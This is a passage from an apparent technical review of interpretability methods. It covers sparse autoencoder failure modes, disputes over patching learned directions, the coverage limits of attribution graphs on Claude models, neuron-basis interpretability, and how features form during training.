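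The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. Barez and colleagues list splitting, absorption and instability across seeds among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In splitting, a small dictionary might have one feature for American states, while a larger one has separate features for southern and western states. Both can describe the activations correctly at different levels of detail, but the number of features an analyst reports depends partly on the dictionary size they chose.

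Absorption makes a feature's label misleading. Suppose the activation for "Texas" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "state" and "Texas". An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two active features, with strengths that add up to 2. If the "Texas" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is lower for this solution, so the "state" feature may not activate on "Texas" even though it activates on other states. Someone who used it to find every mention of a state would miss Texas, and the examples behind its label would not reveal the omission.

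### Patching a dormant pathway

Causal tests have an advantage here, because changing an activation that the model never uses should have no effect. This reasoning works when the analyst replaces a whole component, but it can fail for a single direction. To patch along a direction v of length one, the analyst computes

new activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h is the activation on the input under study and h′ is the activation on the other input. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

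Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong using a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first neuron, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the network simply returns x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a connection but is dormant, since its value is always 0. The third does all the work. Now suppose the analyst patches from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally:

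1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. Along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, these have readings of 1/√2 and 5/√2. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from the disconnected neuron.
3. The patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0), and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

The patch changes the output exactly as replacing the input would, although the third neuron is still 1. It takes information from the disconnected neuron and passes it to the output through the dormant neuron, a route the network never uses on its own.

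MLP layers have a lot of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences of the "Mary and John" kind and looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They found it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction whose patch changes the output in the intended way. They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, where 100% closes the gap:

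| Location | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the layer doesn't normally pass on the information that its learned direction seems to carry. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in both checks. They consider that direction a success, and infer that the method can find real features if researchers add such tests.

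In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the third neuron in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the genuine pathway. Patching from 5 into 1 then gives an output of only 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects this neuron. If the analyst stretches the remaining part back to length one before patching, the output is 5, but the misleading direction then passes too. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction there is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can make the two directions swap roles.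 They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as closing half the gap, even though the model's behaviour would not noticeably change. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues did reproduce the finding that the information is mainly in the residual stream and that the MLP carries hardly any. The two groups disagree about whether the MLP direction is a false discovery or a negative result, which depends on how success is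 measured. The MLP's −8% does not depend on the disputed test, and it is enough to show that a partial shift in the scores can be a poor guide to a component's normal role.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why learned directions often have a larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. If one part has an effect of 140 and the whole has an effect of 120, the rest must have an effect of about −20. An objective that rewards larger effects will select the first part and exclude the opposing one. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as patching the entire activation there. Across fourteen models, most of the excess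 disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of the whole instead of maximising the effect. By this standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream has an inflated score, since its 140.7% exceeds the whole activation's 123.6%, though the direction may still be in the right place.

### When the map does the work

DAS looks for an algorithm's variables along straight directions, so it may miss features that lie on curved surfaces. More flexible maps from activations to variables could capture such features, but Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the map is unrestricted, almost any algorithm counts as the one a network implements.

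XOR again shows how this happens. One algorithm stores the two input bits and compares them at the end. Another computes P, which is 1 if at least one bit is 1, and Q, which is 1 if both are, and then outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. Suppose a network computes XOR correctly and has a hidden layer with a different activation for each of the four inputs. An unrestricted map can match this layer to either algorithm by working like a lookup table. For the first algorithm, it labels each activation with the two input bits. For the second, it labels each activation with P and Q, plus an extra label to distinguish the two inputs for which P is 1 and Q is 0.

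An interchange intervention may create a combination that no input produces, such as P = 0 and Q = 1, for which the second algorithm outputs 0. The table can assign this combination to any unused activation that makes the network output 0. Both algorithms then pass every interchange intervention on these inputs, however the network computes its outputs. Passing therefore shows only that the layer has a different activation for each input and that some activation of the layer produces each output.

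According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the proof by Sutter and colleagues shows that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. Requiring the map to be linear assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which may be false for some features, and it reduces the problem without fully removing it. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues as saying that a linear map can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map has learned part of the task. A score of this kind therefore means little unless researchers limit the map and justify the limit they chose.

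### What the proposed remedies would catch

The most direct remedy is to compare every result with a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism in question. If B random copies go through the same analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomised copies are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048, without retraining the language model. This comparison would have flagged the sentiment probes and the SAE scores that random transformers can match. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything. No null of this kind would reduce the 85 XOR circuits to one, because all of them compute XOR in the trained network.

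To tell an explanation from an artefact of the method, researchers have to state the alternative explanations and report which ones survive testing. For example, if someone finds a circuit containing only neuron A, but neuron B alone fits equally well, they should report that too. For learned directions, one alternative is that the training objective produced the effect. Researchers can test this by patching the whole activation or by retraining with a different objective.

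Repeating the analysis with other seeds, prompts and settings gives an estimate of its uncertainty. This would expose SAE features that appear in one training run but not the next. It is less useful for catching errors that recur in every run. For example, the sparsity penalty encourages absorption each time, so ten SAEs could all learn a "state" feature that does not activate on Texas.

Held-out interventions are tests that played no part in finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment for learning each direction from a single pair of facts and evaluating it on the same pair. Testing on new facts would expose a direction that works only for the facts it was learned from, and testing on new inputs would expose a map that works like a lookup table. But new inputs alone would not have exposed the direction in GPT-2's MLP, which Makelov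 and colleagues had already evaluated on unseen names and sentence templates. That required a different kind of intervention, patching the whole layer. It is obvious which interventions to try in the example with neurons A and B, but in a large model a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

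## How much of a large model's computation do current tools capture?

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still leave out most of what a model does. Coverage is easiest to measure for methods that swap a readable imitation into the model, such as SAEs and transcoders, because researchers can compare the imitation with the part it replaces. If y is the real output of a component and ŷ is the imitation's output, the reconstruction error over a large sample of tokens is

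total of |y − ŷ|² ÷ total of |y|²

The error is the squared length of the part of the output that the imitation misses, divided by the squared length of the whole output. Some versions subtract the average output first. A perfect imitation has an error of 0, and one that outputs only zeros has an error of 1. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and reached an error of 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, 10 million features gave an error of 11.5%, with 88 active. Because the error uses squared lengths, an error of 21.7% means that the missing part is almost half as long as the output itself.

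Reconstruction error gives every direction equal weight, but a small error in a direction that later layers depend on can do a lot of damage. Researchers therefore also measure how much the imitation raises the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. They often report the share of loss recovered, which was 90% in the earlier example, where the imitation raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.4.

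Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that such percentages don't show how much ability the model has lost. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model predicting no better than one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. This is because a loss that is already low takes a lot more computing power to reduce further. Suppose no model can get below a loss of 1.7, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes 30% of the loss above that floor. The model in the example goes from 0.3 above the floor to 0.7 above it, and making up the difference would take more than a hundred times as much computing power. Neel Nanda replied that the right curve relating loss to computing power is hard to find for a real model, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. Their usefulness depends on how they compare with simpler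 methods on practical tasks.

Bushnaq's estimate was for a single SAE, but tracing a computation from prompt to output requires imitating many layers at once, and each imitation takes as input a residual stream that the earlier ones have distorted. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLPs in their research model, the modified model chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original got wrong or that were easy to predict. If each imitation independently had a 96% chance of preserving the right answer, all 17 would preserve it 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷). With 50 layers the figure would be 13%, and with 100 layers 2%. Real errors are not independent, and some cancel out, but the calculation shows how small errors at each layer can combine to make the whole imitation inaccurate.

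The error terms in an attribution graph correct this drift on the chosen prompt. Coverage then depends on how much of the output's causes trace back to features and how much to error terms. To calculate this, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to one. If the matrix A contains these shares, A² gives the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three steps, and so on, and the sum of all the powers gives the total influence of each node on the output. They report two scores:

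- The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight on influential nodes.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt.

In one example from the research model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because every step back loses something to error terms. If each step keeps 80%, two steps keep 64% and three keep 51%. For the same prompt, ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer each, had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Their graphs tend to have longer paths. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders.

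### Tracing a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues used this method in March 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. They supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

The researchers traced back from "rabbit" to the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they pruned the graph to the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They then labelled and grouped the remaining features, as they had for the Dallas prompt.

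Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. In a second graph, starting from the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, so the planned ending seems to have also affected the words before it.

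The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before testing them on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model rewrote the line so that it ended naturally in "habit". They also added a "green" feature from a different poem at each position in turn, while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". It affected the last word only when they added it at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, for example, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

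The injections show that a word represented at the line break can control the whole line. The suppression experiment is better evidence that the model normally writes this way, because it removes a representation the model produced itself. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The graphs don't show which happened, so a step missing from a graph is weak evidence that the model skipped it.

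### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the published cases, which are successes, cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Fixed attention patterns are one of the main causes of failure. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The attribution graph has edges from "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", which is correct but unhelpful because it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The model presumably did so because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" earlier. A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended had the same problem. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active just after the option "(B)", but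 it did not include the step in which the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

In other cases the error terms hide the mechanism. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, though an answer sometimes depends on a feature staying off. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model made up an answer, an analyst needs to know what turned these features off, but tens of millions of features are inactive, and there is no obvious way to tell which ones to add to the graph.

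The features are often narrower than the concepts people want to use. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Analysts therefore group features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. The researchers tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Labelling is also error-prone. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete test exists for a feature like "harmful request".

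Pruning a graph to make it readable reduces its coverage further. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and stricter pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure the coverage of these diagrams, because they had deliberately left out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics.

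The causal tests support only the broad structure of the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the copy used to build the graph, the two responded similarly one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. For many tests on individual prompts, the researchers also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

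### Later improvements

Breaking attention scores into pairs of features can fill the gap in attention. An attention head computes each score by taking the dot product of a query and a key, which are both linear functions of the residual stream at their positions once the scaling factors are fixed. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. For Aunt Sally, the pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". Later work has added such pairs to attribution graphs and recovered steps that the original graphs missed. The pairs make the graphs more complicated, though, because 235 active features at each of two positions give about 55,000 pairs for a single attention head.

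Better labels may also help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features with similar labels related to green, both active when Claude reads a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature connects mainly to features for the numerical codes that computers use for colours, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green. In ten groups of similar-looking features, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to pick the one that affected a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 using only examples of text that activate each feature. When it was also given the tokens each feature promotes and the later features each one connects to, its score improved to 0.355. These are preliminary results on deliberately difficult cases,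 but they suggest that the usual way of labelling features is a poor guide to what they do.

Other researchers have tried to improve the imitation. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaces a dense layer with many specialised sublayers, only some of which are active on any token. A transcoder feature can write only one fixed vector, while a sublayer can carry out a small computation, which makes it easier for the replacement layer to be both sparse and accurate. Other work aims to make the analysis less laborious. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents an open library for building and testing these graphs, which its developers have used on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to interpret the graphs automatically, so far only for short factual prompts on the small model Gemma-2-2B.

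### From one token to a long answer

An attribution graph explains one token. To explain the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues needed one graph for "rabbit" and another for "like", and they had to guess that "like" was worth studying. They say that when the method works, the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one or two hours. At an hour per graph, a 1,000-token answer would take one person about six months of full-time work. Most of those tokens are probably uninteresting, but the analyst has to know which ones to skip.

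A larger problem is that each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. If a model makes a mistake early in a calculation and then works correctly from the wrong number, a graph for the final answer will trace that answer to the wrong number in the model's own text. The explanation for the mistake is in the graph for the earlier token. Models also usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so an unlikely word can change the direction of the rest of an answer even though no mechanism inside the model determined that the word would come up.

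*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses part of this problem with CAGE, a method that builds a graph whose nodes are parts of the prompt and the model's earlier outputs. The weights into each output sum to one. Suppose a prompt contains two facts, A and B. The model writes an intermediate step that depends 90% on A and 10% on B, and its final answer depends 70% on that step and 30% directly on B. Multiplying along the paths gives A a share of 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% and B a share of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%. A method that looked only at the prompt's direct effects would miss A. Across several models and datasets, CAGE made attributions to the prompt up to 40% more faithful on average. But it only shows which text influenced which other text, so it does not replace a graph of the features inside the model.

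### Curved features and the unexplained remainder

Some of what a dictionary misses may not consist of single directions. Numbers are the clearest example. A model can represent the last digit of a number as a point on a circle, placing digit d at 36 × d degrees, so that 9 is next to 0 and adding a number means rotating by the matching angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, found small subspaces in language models that encode a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserved much of the models' ability to add.

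A dictionary can approximate a circle by using a separate feature for each digit. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 shows roughly this. One path estimates the sum at about 92, another looks up that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they produce 95. Features and circles both fit the evidence fairly well, but the list of features omits that the digits form a circle, and the circles don't account for features such as one for sums that begin with 95. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of their less readable features are by-products of splitting a periodic representation into separate features. Nobody knows how many of the concepts in a large model have a shape like this.

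The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct also seems to have structure. Larger dictionaries reduce it more than they would if it were random noise, which suggests that some of it consists of features too rare for a smaller dictionary to learn. The scrambled request for malware is further evidence. Haiku refused it, so the model must have recovered the meaning of the words somewhere, and almost everything at those positions was in the error terms. This gap is a problem for anyone checking a model's safety, because unusual inputs are the ones they most need to understand.

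### Are neurons readable after all?

Dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. If neurons are interpretable after all, researchers may not need an imitation of the model, with its error terms, because neurons are already part of the model. Neurons also don't change with the random seed used to train a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known cases came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer seemed full of neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of features. When Cammarata retrained it with more modern architectural features but the same size and data, he found at least 99% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

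Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most neurons that appear to have unrelated jobs started with one and extended it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. This is a serious difficulty, since a broad enough definition could connect almost any two jobs.

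A month later, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, simulating a removed neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

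Whether 2.9% is small depends on the scale, as with SAEs. On the illustrative curve above, with a starting loss of 2.0, it would correspond to a model trained with about a third of the computing power. That is still far better than the imitations Bushnaq described. But the 92.2% excludes the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the pruned model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all these neurons together reduces the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12%.

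The same study applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which supports Goodfire's view, but they also have many more neurons, so the number they needed per token went up:

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
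| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The number of units matters to a person trying to understand a computation, and 286,000 neurons is over a thousand times the 235 features active on an average token in Haiku's transcoder. The comparison isn't quite fair to neurons, because the transcoder leaves out far more of the computation and because an explanation of one answer needs only the neurons that affected it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and traces circuits directly through neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons on that group's own measures of interpretability and graph coverage. The two groups selected neurons and calculated their effects differently, so it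 isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, the neurons in that expert will seem selective even if they would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

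Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations they did not foresee, and asks how Goodfire's results would hold up on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A useful description should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. A neuron could do one thing in ordinary web text and another in a jailbreak, and an average loss over ordinary text would barely reflect the second.

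Researchers can depend less on the choice of text by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes to the answer "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, but its output is the same in both cases. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Looking at outputs makes many neurons easier to interpret, but researchers still have to explain why the model used the neuron in each case.

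### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can also change the model itself to make it easier to explain. In a weight-sparse model, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Researchers then choose a simple task and remove every component the model doesn't need for it, holding the removed components at their average activations. The remaining circuit can be small enough to follow connection by connection. Because it consists of the model's own weights, it involves no imitation and has no reconstruction error. It may still depend on which prompts define the task.

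The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need much more computing power than ordinary models to reach the same ability, because the chips that train large models are fast at multiplying full matrices and scattered zeros do little to speed them up. A readable sparse model also doesn't explain the dense models people already use, which may do the same task differently.

Mixture-of-experts designs may need less computing power, because the router can skip whole blocks of computation. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, chose such a design because training a large sparse network directly takes so much computing power. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its nonlinear function, so the layer's only nonlinearity is the choice of neurons. He reports that this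 improves both interpretability and computational efficiency. If the result holds for the largest models, developers could get more readable layers without giving up efficiency, but they would have to choose the design before training.

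## What can be learned about how representations form and change in training?

During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, and researchers can run the same interpretability tools on each one. This lets them test claims about circuits in ways that a finished model doesn't allow. If a circuit is responsible for a behaviour, the two should appear at about the same time, and speeding up or delaying the circuit's formation should also speed up or delay the behaviour.

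### Induction heads and modular addition

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B. The model can predict C using two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now holds the information that the previous token was B.
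2. At the second B, the induction head forms a query that matches this information. It attends to C and raises the score for C as the next token.

This is presumably how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Aunt" with "Sally" in the earlier example.

Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson's group traced induction heads through training. The group measured how much the model benefits from extra context by subtracting its prediction loss at the 50th token of a text from its loss at the 500th. This difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump.

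Two events can coincide without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, so that an induction head needed only one layer. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and in deeper models the transition came earlier than it did without the change. Removing an induction head from a trained model could have shown only that the model relies on it after training.

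In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained an unusual learning curve in a small transformer they had trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network soon answered its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new ones stayed near chance for a long time before rising sharply. Researchers call this pattern grokking.

The finished network adds by rotation, like the language models that place digits on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, n sits at 30 × n degrees. The network represents the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b, and combines them using identities such as

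cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(θa + θb − θc), which is highest when c is correct. For 9 + 5, the answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score 0.87. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from several rotation speeds. For example, if another hand turns by 150 degrees per hour, the correct answer's two scores add up to 2, and no wrong answer totals more than 1.

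Nanda and colleagues could look for the algorithm in earlier checkpoints once they knew what it was. They used progress measures, numbers computed from a network's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. For example, an analyst can test how well each checkpoint performs using only the rotation speeds that the finished network uses. The rotation circuit grew gradually throughout the plateau. Accuracy on new examples jumped when the circuit was complete, and the network then lost the components that had memorised the training examples.

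Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between these two solutions. Weight decay, a training rule that pushes weights towards zero, favours the one that produces the same outputs with smaller weights. They predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalise or acquire it only in part, and confirmed both predictions in experiments. Barez and colleagues caution that grokking experiments differ from language model training in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to language models.

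### One dictionary for many checkpoints

In a language model, nobody knows the finished algorithms in advance, so researchers need to follow features whose purpose they discover along the way. A separate SAE for each checkpoint would produce lists of features with no reliable way to match them. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints:

z = φ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b), ĥ₁ = D₁z + c₁, ĥ₂ = D₂z + c₂, …

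Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two checkpoints on the same token. The checkpoints share the feature strengths z, but each feature has its own direction at each checkpoint, stored in the columns of D₁ and D₂. Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a penalty on each feature's strength times the length of its direction. If a feature is useful only for late checkpoints, its direction should shrink almost to zero at the early ones, so the direction's length measures how present the feature is at each checkpoint.

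Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints around large changes in accuracy or activations. In Pythia, accuracy on the agreement tests rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

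To find the features that mattered for the task, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if a feature's strength were zero. They call this the feature's indirect effect, and they approximated it with gradients. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at all the checkpoints. These shares for Pythia show a change from particular words and word fragments to broader grammatical categories:

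| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy barely changed after 4 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. BLOOM's features also kept changing after its accuracy levelled off. Early in training, BLOOM had separate features for some grammatical roles in different languages. By the end, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of their most important agreement features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

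The shares don't show how large an effect is. They also leave out its sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks evenly shared. The labels depend on human judgement, and Bayazit and colleagues note that early features are especially hard to interpret.

### When features appear

With many more checkpoints, researchers can estimate when each feature forms. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Around the same step, feature directions turned by almost 90 degrees, and after that they rotated slowly. Most features that formed lasted for over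 60% of the checkpoints.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which fits the order the induction mechanism requires. But this is at least 20 billion tokens into training, much later than the 2.5 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported for induction heads. The difference may come from the models or from how each group defined induction. Ge and colleagues looked for features in a single layer that activate on a repeated pair of tokens but not on its first occurrence, whereas Olsson and colleagues looked at where attention heads attend.

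More broadly, they found that complex features tend to form later, although the correlation was only moderate (0.31 across 100 features, with Claude Sonnet 4 rating the complexity). Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a similar pattern from outputs alone, with models' predictions first following the frequencies of single words and then increasingly those of five-word sequences. At the peak of the first phase, such simple statistics explained 86–98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words.

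The training step at which a behaviour appears in the output may still be a misleading guide to when the underlying representation formed, because the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into token scores, is learning too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where "are" is correct and "is" is wrong. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

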